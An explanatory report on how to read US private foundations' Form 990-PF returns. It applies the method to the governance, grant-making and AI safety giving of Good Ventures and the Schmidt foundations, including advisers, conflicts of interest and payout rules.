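# Who governs the Good Ventures, Schmidt, Musk and Thiel foundations, and what their tax returns show of AI safety giving

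## What does a foundation's tax return reveal about who controls it?

A private foundation is a US charity that gets its money mainly from one person, family or company and usually makes grants. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, treats a charity exempt from tax under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code as a private foundation unless it fits one of the public charity categories, as churches, hospitals, schools and organisations with broad public support do. Each private foundation must file an annual public return, Form 990-PF, which names its managers and itemises its grants.

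Five foundations built on technology fortunes often appear on lists of funders of AI safety, the field that works to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm. They are the Good Ventures Foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook; the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation and the Schmidt Family Foundation, both tied to Wendy Schmidt and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; the Musk Foundation of Elon Musk; and the Thiel Foundation of the investor Peter Thiel. Their tax returns support that reputation to very different degrees.

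### Finding the right return

US tax returns are normally confidential, but foundations' returns are public. According to the IRS's *Instructions for Form 990-PF* for 2025 returns, a foundation must let anyone read its recent returns at its office and must send copies on request unless it has posted them online. The same rules apply to its original application for tax exemption, which normally includes its founding documents. The IRS also publishes the returns. A foundation that withholds a return can be fined $25 a day, up to $13,000, and one that files nothing for three years in a row loses its exemption.

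The most convenient place to read the returns is Nonprofit Explorer, a free database from the newsroom ProPublica. The safest search term is the employer identification number (EIN), the nine-digit number under which an organisation files. Each organisation has one page, with headline figures for each year and links to the complete returns. Only the complete returns list the grants. On *Good Ventures Foundation*, as on its other pages, ProPublica describes its summary data as a subset of the full form and cautions that amended returns may be missing. Some years have no summary. For 2016 and 2017, ProPublica's *The Eric And Wendy Schmidt Fund For Strategic Innovation* has only downloadable documents, with no extracted figures.

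Searching for a foundation by name can turn up the wrong one. The foundation connected with Eric and Wendy Schmidt has the EIN 20-4170342, and ProPublica's *The Schmidt Family Foundation* lists its total assets as $1.83 billion for 2023. ProPublica's *Schmidt Family Foundation*, without the "The", covers an unrelated trust (EIN 13-6808881) that has JPMorgan Chase Bank as trustee and held $9.2 million in assets at the end of 2024. TheShareWay, a commercial grants directory, lists a *Schmidt Family Foundation* in Sarasota, Florida (EIN 61-0921414) and a *The Schmidt Family Foundation* in Schulenburg, Texas (EIN 26-0742462). ProPublica also has entries with similar names, such as *Anthony A Schmidt Family Foundation* and *Karl And Karen Schmidt Family Foundation Inc*.

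Two Musk Foundations have also filed tax returns. The current one has the employer identification number (EIN) 85-2133087. For the older one, EIN 77-0587507, Intellispect's *Musk Foundation* shows a latest return for the year to June 2021, and TheShareWay's *Musk Foundation* shows assets of $0.

Commercial directories also make errors when they copy data. GrantExec's *The Schmidt Family Foundation* lists the Monterey Bay Aquarium Foundation in Nantucket, Massachusetts, which suggests that its columns are misaligned. In such a table, the purpose listed for a grant may belong to the row above or below it.

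### The form, part by part

Six places on Form 990-PF help show who controls a foundation. Their part numbers depend on the age of the return, because the IRS has removed the old Part V, which covered a reduced tax rate, and the number of every later part has dropped by one. The IRS's *Instructions for Form 990-PF* (2018) list the officers in Part VIII, and the contents list of O'Reilly's *Tax Compliance and Administrative Issues*, a handbook chapter, places the payout calculation in Parts X to XIII.

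| Part now | Part on older returns | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| VI-A | VII-A | New major donors, companies the foundation owns, gifts to donor-advised funds |
| VI-B | VII-B | Transactions with disqualified persons, and other restricted activities |
| VII | VIII | Officers, directors and trustees; highest-paid employees and contractors |
| IX–XII | X–XIII | The required payout |
| XIV | XV | Managers who are major donors; grants paid and approved |
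| XVI | XVII | Transfers to tax-exempt groups that are not charities |

In Part VII of its return, a foundation first lists everyone who was an officer, director or trustee at any time in the year, paid or not, and anyone who held similar powers under another title. It also gives each person's title, average weekly hours, pay, benefits and expense allowances. Directors and trustees make up the board and hold legal authority over the foundation, but an officer such as a treasurer or secretary may have no vote. If the foundation pays a management company for a director's services, it must report the money as though it had paid the director.

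After the board, the return lists the five highest-paid employees and the five highest-paid professional contractors, including only those paid more than $50,000. The Musk Foundation's return for 2024 lists three unpaid directors, each working an hour a week or less, and no employee above that threshold, so someone not on its payroll presumably does much of the work behind its grants.

In Part XIV, the foundation must name any manager who has given more than 2% of all the contributions it has ever received, if those gifts exceed $5,000. A board member who has given that much therefore appears twice in the return, once as a director and once as a donor. Foundations also check a box in this part if they give only to recipients they have already selected and take no applications.

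The return then lists the foundation's grants, giving the recipient, its legal status, the purpose and the amount for each. One list covers grants the foundation paid during the year. A second covers grants it approved that year but had not yet paid, and leaves out unpaid grants approved in earlier years. Adding the two lists together over several years counts many grants twice, once at approval and again at payment.

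Part VI-B deals with disqualified persons, meaning major donors, foundation managers, certain relatives of either, and businesses in which such people together hold more than 35%. The foundation must answer yes or no on whether it bought property from such a person, sold it to them or leased it with them, lent to or borrowed from them, exchanged goods or services with them, paid them, or transferred assets to them. Another question covers payments to government officials. A "yes" is not an admission of wrongdoing, since the law has exceptions. The answers are limited evidence because a "yes" comes without a name or an amount.

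The IRS tests whether a foundation or its insiders control another organisation by asking whether they could combine their votes or positions to make it spend money or stop it from spending. The same test can be applied to the foundation itself. This is easy when the board has two or three members, consisting of the donor and a spouse or employee. It is harder to do from the return alone when the board is larger, because the voting rules are in the bylaws, which a foundation attaches to its return only when it has changed them.

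### The required payout

Whoever controls a private foundation has wide freedom over where the money goes and little over whether it goes at all. The law sets a yearly minimum, which the foundation works out in Parts IX and X:

**Required payout = 5% × (A − 1.5% × A) − T + R**

*A* is the average market value of the foundation's investments over the year, less any debt it took on to buy them. The foundation averages securities and cash monthly and values most other assets once a year. The 1.5% is an allowance for cash the foundation needs for day-to-day charitable work. *T* is its tax for the year, mainly a 1.39% tax on net investment income. *R* is mostly grant money that previously counted towards the payout and has since come back to the foundation.

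Take a foundation with average investments of $1 billion. The cash allowance removes $15 million, and 5% of the remaining $985 million is $49.25 million. With $20 million of net investment income the tax is $278,000, and if a grantee has returned $1 million, the required payout comes to $49.97 million. (The same steps give the Musk Foundation $446 million for 2024.)

The foundation has until the end of the following year to spend this sum, so it can legally run a full year behind. Grants and the reasonable costs of making them both count towards the sum, and any excess spending carries forward for five years.

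According to the IRS's *Taxes on failure to distribute income*, a foundation that misses the deadline owes a 30% tax on the shortfall for each year or part of a year that the shortfall lasts, and a further 100% if it has not made up the difference within 90 days of an IRS notice. It must still make the missed payout, though the IRS may waive the 30% tax if the foundation had reasonable cause and has corrected the failure, according to the agency's *Taxes on private foundation failure to distribute income*. A foundation that falls $10 million short would owe $3 million in tax and still have to give away the $10 million. If it ignored the notice, it would owe another $10 million in tax.

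### Easy mistakes

ProPublica's Nonprofit Explorer puts directors and staff in one pay table headed "Key Employees and Officers", which readers can easily mistake for a list of the board. The table is sorted by pay, so unpaid directors appear near the bottom. The Schmidt Fund's table for 2024 has fifteen names, but only Eric and Wendy Schmidt are board members. Titles can mislead too, since an "executive director" may be an employee with no seat on the board. Some of the people listed run companies that the foundation owns, because the IRS requires those companies' officers on the same list. Others may have left during the year. Readers can identify the board from the first line of Part VII in the full return.

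Asset figures can also mislead because a foundation reports its assets both at book value, the figure in its accounts, and at market value. On ProPublica's pages, assets minus liabilities equal net assets to the dollar, as they must in the form's book-value columns, so the headline total there is book value. The market value is on the first page of the form, at item I. The two values are close for a foundation that keeps its investments near market value in its accounts, but the Musk Foundation reported $463 million at book value and $14.7 billion at market value for the end of 2024. Nearly all of the gap comes from corporate stock that it carries at $5.7 million, probably because donated shares are still recorded at the donor's original cost. The difference between book and market value might also explain why GrantExec lists $1.59 billion for The Schmidt Family Foundation in 2023 and ProPublica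 lists $1.83 billion, but so might a copying error.

Returns can also be out of date. A return is due four and a half months after the foundation's financial year ends, and an automatic extension adds six months. A foundation on the calendar year can therefore file its 2024 return in November 2025, 22 months after a grant it made in January 2024. The latest return on ProPublica's page for Good Ventures covers the year to 30 June 2024, so its board list is almost two and a half years old in December 2026. The year on the form can also be confusing, because a foundation whose year runs from July 2023 to June 2024 files on the 2023 form, while ProPublica lists the return under 2024.

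### What the form leaves out

The form has no place for votes, minutes or the name of whoever proposed a grant. If a board approves an outside adviser's recommendations almost unchanged, its return will look the same as if it had picked every recipient itself. This matters most for Good Ventures, because Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025) recommends most of its grants.

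Much giving also never appears on the form. The return covers a limited liability company that the foundation wholly owns, but not one that the donor owns personally, which has no duty to publish its grants. A donor can also write a personal cheque, which does not appear in any foundation's filing. Donors can give to advocacy groups too, which are non-profits with more freedom to lobby than charities, but Part XVI would list such a payment only if the foundation made it.

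A foundation's return only partly discloses giving through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a public charity from which the donor recommends grants. The foundation must disclose in Part VI-A that it paid into a fund over which it or its insiders have advisory privileges, and explain whether it counted the money towards its required payout, but the return doesn't show where the fund sends the money. For example, the Musk Foundation's 2024 return lists a $25 million payment to Fidelity Charitable, a large sponsor of such accounts, for "support of public charities", and nobody can trace that money to a final recipient through public filings. A return that lists no AI safety grants is therefore good evidence that the foundation made none, but only weak evidence that its donor hasn't funded AI safety.

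### Sorting the grants

Form 990-PF has no code for AI, so any total for AI safety giving depends on how grants are classified. In this report, a grant counts as "AI safety" if its stated purpose is AI safety or governance, or if its recipient works mainly on them. Other grants for AI research, education or use count as "other AI". A grant is "unclear" if its recipient does some AI work but its stated purpose does not show whether the money funded that work.

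The IRS asks for a purpose more detailed than "charitable" or "educational", but foundations often write little more. The Musk Foundation gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology $1.5 million in 2024 to "support research programs", which could be in any field. "General support" doesn't identify a subject either, so classifying such a grant depends on the recipient. A general grant to a small AI safety institute counts in full, even if the institute spends some of it on other work, while one to a university with an AI safety centre is classed as unclear, even if the centre receives all of it. Deciding whether an organisation works "mainly" on AI safety also takes judgement, and two careful readers could disagree about a think tank that covers both AI and biosecurity. If a foundation describes its grants loosely, its AI safety total is closer to a minimum than to an estimate, and the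 unclear grants should be listed beside it as a separate figure.

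## Who runs Good Ventures, and who chooses its AI safety grants?

Good Ventures has a board of three people and no employees. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who are married, hold two of the three seats, so together they can approve or refuse any grant. Staff at Coefficient Giving find and assess the AI safety grants, and the couple sit on its boards too.

### The board

ProPublica lists the same four people in every Good Ventures return for the fiscal years ending June 2016 through June 2024. Tuna is president and a director, and Moskovitz is secretary, treasurer and a director. The third director is Divesh Makan, a partner at ICONIQ Capital, which manages money for wealthy technology families. Tom Van Loben Sels is assistant secretary, an officer without a board seat. In August 2026, Good Ventures' *Governance* still named the same three directors but now called Tuna chair.

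Good Ventures' return for the year to June 2023 lists each of the four as working one hour a week, unpaid. The hours on such forms are often nominal, but they give a sense of scale. The foundation made 493 grants in the year to June 2024, according to the directory Grantable. Three directors working an hour a week each would have had a combined total of about 19 minutes per grant, even if they had done nothing else.

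The couple's power also comes from their money. Moskovitz gave the foundation $1.91 billion in the year to June 2023, nearly all of it in listed shares that he transferred on a single day. The only other donor that year was the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, which gave $161,864. Good Ventures counted $337.7 million towards its required payout, against a minimum of $196.8 million, so the legal minimum did not determine how much it gave.

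ProPublica's page stops at June 2024. Another directory, Kindora, has figures labelled 2026 that seem to come from the next return, for the year ending in June 2025. They include grants for the winter 2024–25 intake of an AI safety training programme, which fits that period. Kindora shows $10.1 billion in assets and $293.5 million in giving, but Tuna is the only board member it names.

### The staff behind the grants

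In November 2025, Open Philanthropy's *Governance* said that Good Ventures had no employees and relied on Open Philanthropy's staff for research and recommendations. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, describes itself as "outsourced foundation staff" for Good Ventures.

Coefficient Giving is a group of legal entities. According to its *Our Structure*, the staff who investigate and recommend grants work for Coefficient Giving LLC, a company that makes no grants. Most of the researchers work for a separate non-profit, Coefficient Giving Research. Grant money comes from Good Ventures, donor-advised funds, a public charity called Coefficient Giving Advisors, or an advocacy group called the Coefficient Giving Action Fund.

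Alexander Berger is chief executive of Coefficient Giving. He sits on the LLC's four-person board with Tuna, who chairs it, Moskovitz and Elie Hassenfeld. Hassenfeld runs GiveWell, a charity evaluator that helped to create Open Philanthropy and has Tuna on its board. The research non-profit's board consists of Tuna, Moskovitz, Berger and Rakesh Mehta, who has taken the seat that Makan held in November 2025. The couple therefore hold half the seats at the organisation that recommends the grants and two-thirds of those at the foundation that awards them. In its tax return, Good Ventures describes the Action Fund, then called the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, as under "common control" with the foundation, and reports no payments to it.

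The return does not show who chose the grants, because neither Open Philanthropy nor its LLC is among the five highest-paid contractors it lists. The highest-paid is Philanthropic Services Corp, which received $14,374,000 for "grant administration", or about 4.5 cents for every dollar of grants paid. It shares an address, 314 Lytton Avenue, Palo Alto, with Good Ventures and with Apercen Partners, the firm that keeps the foundation's books.

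Siviq's *Philanthropic Services Corp*, a page compiled from tax returns, lists two more customers: the Action Fund and Open Philanthropy's research non-profit. They paid the company $31.3 million across six returns. All its known customers therefore belong to the same group. Most likely, the company bills them for the people who handle their grants, and Good Ventures pays for part of Coefficient Giving's work this way. It is unclear who owns the company. Good Ventures answered "no" to the form's question about whether it had paid a disqualified person, so it evidently does not think its insiders hold more than 35% of the company.

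### How a grant reaches the foundation

A grant to Arcadia Impact, a London organisation, shows the steps. Open Philanthropy announced that it had recommended £1,256,600, or about $1,635,580, for an office, effective altruism groups and AI safety projects in London. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources.) Kindora's list of Good Ventures grants includes $1,636,722 to Arcadia Impact to "support effective altruism and AI safety groups". Exchange rates could explain the $1,142 difference.

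Applicants cannot go around the staff. Good Ventures does not review unsolicited requests, and it directs grant seekers to Open Philanthropy's website.

Good Ventures approves recommended grants before paying them. Under GiveWell's 2015 *Attachment C Open Phil roles and responsibilities*, Tuna, as president of Good Ventures, approved grants herself or, if they were large enough, sent them to her grants team or the board. The procedure may have changed since then, but Coefficient Giving still only recommends grants, and Good Ventures still awards them.

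In 2024 the couple used this power of approval to withdraw Good Ventures from several areas that Open Philanthropy's staff had been funding, including wild animal welfare and the possible moral status of digital minds. Moskovitz defended the decision in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, saying the couple had limited capacity to answer for so many causes. Staff could still recommend such grants to other donors, but not to Good Ventures, their main donor.

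Good Ventures kept funding AI safety as a field after the cuts. The couple seem to decide which fields it funds, while the staff pick the recipients within them. How often Tuna turns down an individual AI grant is not public.

### The AI safety grants

Good Ventures paid $320.9 million in grants in the year to June 2023. Under the sorting rule set out earlier, forty grants to organisations count as AI safety. They come to about $44.8 million, or 14% of the total.

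| Class | Amount | Share of all grants | Largest recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | $44.8 million | 14% | Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, $17.9 million; Center for AI Safety, $9.2 million; Redwood Research, $3.0 million |
| Other AI | $9.8 million | 3% | Massachusetts Institute of Technology, $6.0 million; Epoch, $2.0 million |
| Unclear (two largest recipients only) | $38.5 million | 12% | RAND, $26.7 million; Horizon Institute for Public Service, $11.8 million |

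The AI safety total depends heavily on whether it includes the $17,890,000 for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank known mainly for its work on AI and national security. That money makes up 40% of the total. Excluding it, on the view that CSET is primarily a security think tank, leaves $26.9 million.

Counting the unclear grants as AI safety could make the total much higher. RAND, a large policy research organisation, received four grants for "general support", and Good Ventures approved another $23.8 million to be paid later. RAND works on AI risk, but also on defence, health and education, and the return does not show which of these the money supported. Horizon places technology experts in government and think tanks, in fields that include biosecurity as well as AI. If RAND, Horizon, Epoch and the AI research at the Massachusetts Institute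 of Technology all counted as AI safety, the total would be $91.3 million, or 28% of the year's grants.

Most of the grants that are clearly for AI safety are much smaller than CSET's. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, received general grants of $5,160,000 and $4,025,729. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, received $2.1 million, and New York University received $2.0 million for work on truthful and aligned language models. Redwood's $3 million paid for a shared office, but it counts because Redwood works mainly on AI safety.

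Good Ventures also paid about $1.7 million in scholarships to 25 people under its AI Fellows Program. The table omits these scholarships because the return does not show what the fellows were studying.

The $3 million grant to ARC Research Institute does not belong in the AI total. The institute is in Palo Alto, the home of the biomedical Arc Institute, and is almost certainly that organisation under its legal name. "ARC" is also the usual abbreviation for the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety group, but the return lists that group separately, with a $1.25 million grant and an address in Covina, California.

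Even the higher total is well below what the foundation spends on global poverty and health. The OECD's *Development Co‑operation Profiles* put Good Ventures' development finance at $203.4 million in 2024.

Kindora's newer figures are harder to total, because the page lists only 50 grants, apparently the largest. Eight of them clearly meet the definition of AI safety and add up to $16.6 million. They include $4.6 million for MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and $2.5 million for the Centre for the Governance of AI. CSET and the Center for AI Safety are not among the 50. Because the page omits other grants, the $16.6 million is a minimum and does not show that AI safety giving fell.

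### What Coefficient Giving recommends elsewhere

Good Ventures' returns cover only part of the giving that Coefficient Giving directs. The foundation reported about $1.63 billion in charitable spending from its first return to June 2024, including the cost of making grants. The Wikipedia article *Coefficient Giving* says the organization had directed more than $4 billion in grants by June 2025. Good Ventures' spending is less than half of that total, even with Kindora's figure of $293.5 million for the final year added.

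The two totals may not measure the same thing, since Coefficient Giving also advises other donors and might count a multi-year grant in full before anyone has paid it. Even so, a large share of the money has probably gone through other entities, including donor-advised funds.

Longterm Wiki's *MATS Research* reproduces a database entry from May 2025 in which Open Philanthropy recommended giving MATS $23,648,000 over two years, although the wiki marks the entry as having failed a source check. Kindora's list includes no grant of that size. Good Ventures may have paid the grant after June 2025, or another entity may have paid it.

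Open Philanthropy also filed some AI safety grants outside its database's AI categories. It put scholarships from a group called AI Safety Argentina under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", the same heading as the MATS grant. A total that used only the AI categories would therefore be too low.

Coefficient Giving's AI work has also grown since the 2023 return. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy invited applications for about $40 million in grants for technical AI safety research, nearly as much as Good Ventures paid for AI safety in the whole year to June 2023.

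### Policy fellows in Washington

In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that Open Philanthropy was helping to pay for AI advisers in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, largely through Horizon. Critics feared that the advisers would draw lawmakers' attention away from harms AI was already causing and towards speculative catastrophes. They also worried about rules that might favour the leading AI companies, some of which had ties to Open Philanthropy.

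Besides the $11.8 million for Horizon, Good Ventures made nine grants totalling $1.16 million for fellowships in AI or technology policy at eight organisations, according to its tax return for the period ending June 2023. Some were small, such as $25,907 to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and $27,472 to the Center for Democracy and Technology. Good Ventures also gave $927,000 directly to eleven people under a "technology policy fellowship".

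Open Philanthropy replied that it did not choose or place Horizon's fellows. Horizon says in its defence that it promotes no particular policy and that fellows answer to the offices where they work. The main grant is consistent with this, since it was for general support, which leaves spending decisions to Horizon. But a funder of this size can have influence without picking individual fellows, because it can decide whether the programme continues and applicants know who pays for it.

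A tax return shows little about how the fellows affected legislation. Good Ventures answered that it had not tried to influence legislation that year, but the question concerns lobbying, and placing an expert in an office is not legally lobbying.

### The stake in Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, named Moskovitz among the investors in its first large funding round in May 2021. Critics can therefore point out that Tuna and Moskovitz pay for research and policy work that could shape the rules for AI companies while owning part of one. The usual reply is that the couple have pledged to give away most of their wealth, so charities would receive most of any gain. In 2025 they reportedly moved Anthropic shares into a non-profit vehicle. That would address the charge of personal profit, but they would still have a reason to want the company to do well, because their future giving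 would depend partly on its value.

Good Ventures probably did not hold the Anthropic stake directly in June 2023. Its return lists shares in several private companies, including the food company Impossible Foods ($88.9 million) and the fusion company Helion Energy ($27.0 million), but not in Anthropic. The foundation may have held the stake indirectly, through its $173.3 million in venture capital or $847.1 million in private equity, for which the return gives only totals. The most likely owner at that date was Moskovitz himself or one of his companies.

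The return does show a much larger financial interest in AI, which gets less attention. In June 2023 Good Ventures held $1.11 billion of shares in Microsoft, Nvidia, Alphabet and the chip companies TSMC and ASML. Those five holdings made up 46% of its $2.41 billion in company shares.

Good Ventures paid $1.56 million that year to Value Aligned Research Advisors, one of its investment managers. The firm, based in Princeton, New Jersey, has since become known for an AI-focused hedge fund. The return does not show which manager chose which investments, so the firm may not have chosen any of these shares.

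The profits belong to the foundation and can only go to charitable purposes, but they still create an awkward incentive. An AI boom gives Good Ventures more money for AI safety, and a slowdown, which some people in the field want, would probably shrink its endowment.

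## Who runs the two Schmidt foundations, and which of them funds AI work?

Eric and Wendy Schmidt sit on the boards of both foundations. Nearly all of the two foundations' AI funding in the public record comes from the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation (EIN 46-3460261). The Schmidt Family Foundation (EIN 20-4170342) works mainly on the environment.

The latest figures for both Schmidt foundations are from 2024. ProPublica's records for the Family Foundation end in 2023, when the foundation spent $152 million on charity, but the directory Grantable has figures from the foundation's 2024 return.

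| 2024 return | The Fund | The Family Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | $1.59 billion | $1.99 billion |
| Grants | 379, worth $244.1 million | 695, worth $185.4 million |
| President | Eric Schmidt | Wendy Schmidt |
| Other directors | Wendy Schmidt | Eric Schmidt, Sophie Schmidt, Amy Rao, Maria Seferian, Joseph Sciortino |

The Family Foundation is the larger of the two, but most of the new money has gone to the Fund. From 2021 to 2023 the Fund received $616 million in gifts, while the Family Foundation received $10 million. The Fund's spending has also grown. In 2021 it counted $62.5 million towards its required payout, just above the minimum of $61.2 million. In 2024 its charitable spending was $316 million.

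### The two boards

The Fund's two directors each work one hour a week, unpaid, according to Grantable's *The Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for*. With only two votes, they have to agree unless the bylaws give one of them a casting vote.

Eric Braverman held a third seat until August 2023. He was also chief executive of Schmidt Futures, the couple's main philanthropic organisation at the time, and the Fund paid him $580,800 for full-time work in 2021. The couple already had two of the three votes, so his departure made little difference to who controls the Fund.

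Wendy Schmidt seems to be more active at the Family Foundation than Eric Schmidt. Its 2024 return lists her as working 20 hours a week and him half an hour. Their daughter Sophie also has a seat, so the family holds three of the six votes. Two of the other directors are Sciortino, the executive director, who earned $530,010, and Seferian, the general counsel. The family is therefore unlikely to lose a vote.

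The foundations also share an officer, Frances Babb, who is secretary of the Family Foundation and co-secretary of the Fund but sits on neither board. Jeanne Huey, the Family Foundation's chief financial officer, was acting treasurer of the Fund until December 2018.

### The Fund's staff and the organisations around it

The Fund has a large payroll because it runs its own programmes, whereas Good Ventures has no employees. Kindora's *Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation* puts the Fund's 2024 grants at $228.7 million, which seems to be the cash figure. That leaves about $87 million of the Fund's charitable spending for staff, contractors and programmes.

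The 2024 return lists fifteen people. Ten are directors, officers or heads of units within the Fund, and the other five are its highest-paid employees. Stuart Feldman, president of Schmidt Sciences, earned the most, at $683,667. Mark Greaves, who heads AI work at Schmidt Sciences, earned $452,088.

The Schmidts founded **Schmidt Sciences** in 2024 to bring their science giving together. Schmidt Sciences' *FAQs* say it is a limited liability company and a subsidiary of the Fund, so its grants should appear on the Fund's return. Some of the money it awards may come from elsewhere, however. Its policy on overheads covers any funding it "recommends from any source", which suggests that it also advises other donors or other Schmidt entities.

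Schmidt Futures, from which Schmidt Sciences split off, had a looser legal tie to the Fund. The Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation's *Return of Private Foundation* (2022), which covers 2021, lists Schmidt Futures as the contact for award applicants. The highest-paid contractor it lists is Futures Action Network LLC, which received $11.0 million as "grant advisor" and shared the Fund's address. This LLC is almost certainly the company behind the Schmidt Futures name. If so, the head of the Fund's grant adviser also had a vote on the Fund's board.

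The fee came to about 30 cents per dollar of grants, compared with the 4.5 cents Good Ventures paid for grant administration. It probably covered more than advice, since Schmidt Futures also ran programmes such as Rise, a talent award for teenagers.

**The Special Competitive Studies Project** (SCSP) is a Washington think tank on AI, national security and competition with China. It legally began as an activity of the Fund, which spent $2.0 million on it in 2021. The Fund paid SCSP's chief executive, Yll Bajraktari, $579,500 in 2022, but the 2023 return lists his job as ending that May. The 2024 return lists him again as SCSP's chief executive, unpaid and working five hours a week. The Fund was still paying SCSP's executive vice president, Michael Gable, $418,971. SCSP therefore remained at least partly inside the Fund in 2024, though Bajraktari may have had another employer by then.

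The AI totals below exclude the money the Fund spends directly on SCSP because it is not a grant. That spending would also be hard to classify, since SCSP works on AI policy but the Fund describes SCSP's purpose as strengthening American competitiveness and does not mention safety.

### Who picks the AI grants

Schmidt Sciences does not accept unsolicited proposals. Researchers apply through open calls, and its staff and outside reviewers judge the proposals together. It receives thousands of proposals a year and says it may use AI tools to help evaluate them.

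Michael Belinsky, a director in Schmidt Sciences' AI institute, leads the safety programme. In its 2026 call, Schmidt Sciences asked reviewers to consider each project's quality, cost, feasibility and team, and whether it would plausibly reduce the risks from the most advanced AI systems. The call does not name the outside reviewers. Whether the Schmidts approve individual awards is not public.

Eric Schmidt is more directly involved in AI2050, a fellowship for AI researchers. He conceived the programme and co-chairs it with James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google.

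### The 2024 grants

Kindora labels its list of the Fund's 50 largest grants 2025, but the grants belong to the 2024 return. The revenue and spending on the same page match the 2024 figures, and another directory, Granted AI, dates the same grants to 2024. They add up to $172.8 million, or 71% of that year's total.

None of the 50 grants is for AI safety. Seven are for other AI work and total $30.6 million, about 13% of all the Fund's grants that year.

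| Recipient | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Kyutai, a Paris AI laboratory | General support | $10.44 million |
| FutureHouse | A programme to build an "AI scientist" | $10.00 million |
| Oxford, Michigan and Imperial College London | Postdoctoral posts using AI in science | $6.02 million |
| New York University | Machine learning in climate models | $2.27 million |
| Cambridge | AI in scientific research | $1.84 million |

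Convergent Research, which received six grants worth $26.0 million, is the largest recipient whose link to AI is unclear. It sets up small organisations that each work on one scientific or technical problem. The grants' stated purposes, such as "scientific focused research", don't show whether any of the money went to AI.

The absence of AI safety grants from Kindora's list is weak evidence that the Fund made none, because the list omits 329 grants smaller than $1.2 million, which total about $71 million. Most awards from the Fund's two best-known AI programmes would be too small to make the list. Schmidt Sciences' first AI safety awards averaged about $370,000, and the organisation promised up to $12 million to 25 AI2050 fellows, or at most $480,000 each on average (Schmidt Sciences, 2024).

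Schmidt Sciences announced the safety awards in February 2025, so the Fund probably paid most of the money after the period covered by the 2024 return.

### AI2050

The Schmidts have committed $125 million to AI2050 over five years, according to Wikipedia's article *Schmidt Sciences*. The programme asks researchers to imagine that AI has greatly benefited society by 2050 and to work on what would make that possible. It had 99 fellows by the end of 2025, The American Bazaar reported. In October 2026 it added 28 more, six of them senior fellows and 22 early in their careers, according to ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers.

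Most AI2050 awards count as other AI, since the programme covers the uses of AI as well as its dangers. Some fellows do work on safety. The programme's website includes an interview with Jacob Steinhardt, who studies how to make AI systems reliable and understandable. A fellowship for such work would count as an AI safety grant if the return gave the project's subject. Counting the whole $125 million as AI safety money, however, would greatly overstate the total.

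### The AI safety science programme

The programme's first round is the clearest case of Schmidt money going to AI safety. Schmidt Sciences' *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) lists 27 projects on testing large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and making them less likely to cause harm. The recipients had varied views of the danger and included Yoshua Bengio, who has warned that AI could cause human extinction, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI.

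OpenAI gave the programme access to its models, and one of the recipients, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, sits on OpenAI's board. The Center for AI Safety, which Good Ventures also funds, provided computing power.

Even if the Fund had paid the whole $10 million in one year, that would have been about 4% of its 2024 grants. Good Ventures paid more than four times as much for AI safety in the year to June 2023.

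The 2026 round, under the new name Science of Trustworthy AI, could be much larger. Schmidt Sciences invited proposals for up to $1 million in one tier and for $1 million to $5 million or more in another. Three awards of $5 million would exceed the first round's total. The work closely fits the definition of AI safety, since the call covers why AI systems learn goals their developers did not intend, how to measure and correct this, and how people can oversee systems more capable than they are.

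Applications closed in May 2026, and Schmidt Sciences planned to tell applicants its decisions that summer. The news on its home page, which runs to late October, includes the new AI2050 fellows and $10 million for research on AI and the humanities, but no winners of the safety round, so the total for 2026 is still unknown. The Fund's return for that year is not due until May 2027, or November with an extension.

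Schmidt Sciences also contributes to joint funds. It is one of the backers of the Alignment Project, which has raised £27 million and announced its first 60 grants, according to the AI Security Institute, the UK government body that runs it. It also gave to the AI Safety Fund, which four leading AI companies helped to set up, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The size of its contributions is unclear. The Schmidt fund's tax return would list them as payments to whichever organisation held the money, so it might not name the researchers who eventually received it.

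### Does the Family Foundation fund AI safety?

The Schmidt Family Foundation probably doesn't fund AI safety work, though the public directories are not conclusive. Its main interests are energy, farming, the oceans and human rights. Grantable lists what it calls the foundation's top ten recipients for 2024, including the Apparel Impact Institute ($2.0 million) and the climate group 350.org ($625,000). None of the ten works on AI safety.

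However, every name on that list begins with "A" or a number, so the list seems to come from the start of an alphabetical file. The ten grants total about $8.6 million, less than 5% of the year's giving. An AI safety grant would be unusual for the foundation, but there could be one among the hundreds of grants later in the file.

### Eric Schmidt's influence on AI policy

Eric Schmidt chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created to advise on AI and defence, from 2018 to 2021. In October 2022 Eamon Javers reported for CNBC that Schmidt had invested in AI start-ups during that time, and that venture capital funds he backed had made dozens more investments in them. The commission called for much higher government spending on AI. Critics saw a conflict of interest, because Schmidt could profit from a boom that his advice encouraged.

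Javers found no sign that Schmidt had broken any rules. Schmidt's defenders point out that Congress wanted people from the technology industry on the commission, and most people with that experience own technology investments. This is a good answer to the charge of wrongdoing but a weaker one to the complaint about secrecy, because the public could not see what he owned when it read his recommendations.

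In March 2022 Alex Thompson reported in Politico that Schmidt Futures had indirectly paid two employees of the White House science office, and that more than a dozen people in the office had ties to Schmidt. Schmidt Futures replied that it was one of several donors helping a chronically underfunded office hire experts. The science office denied that this gave Schmidt influence over its policies.

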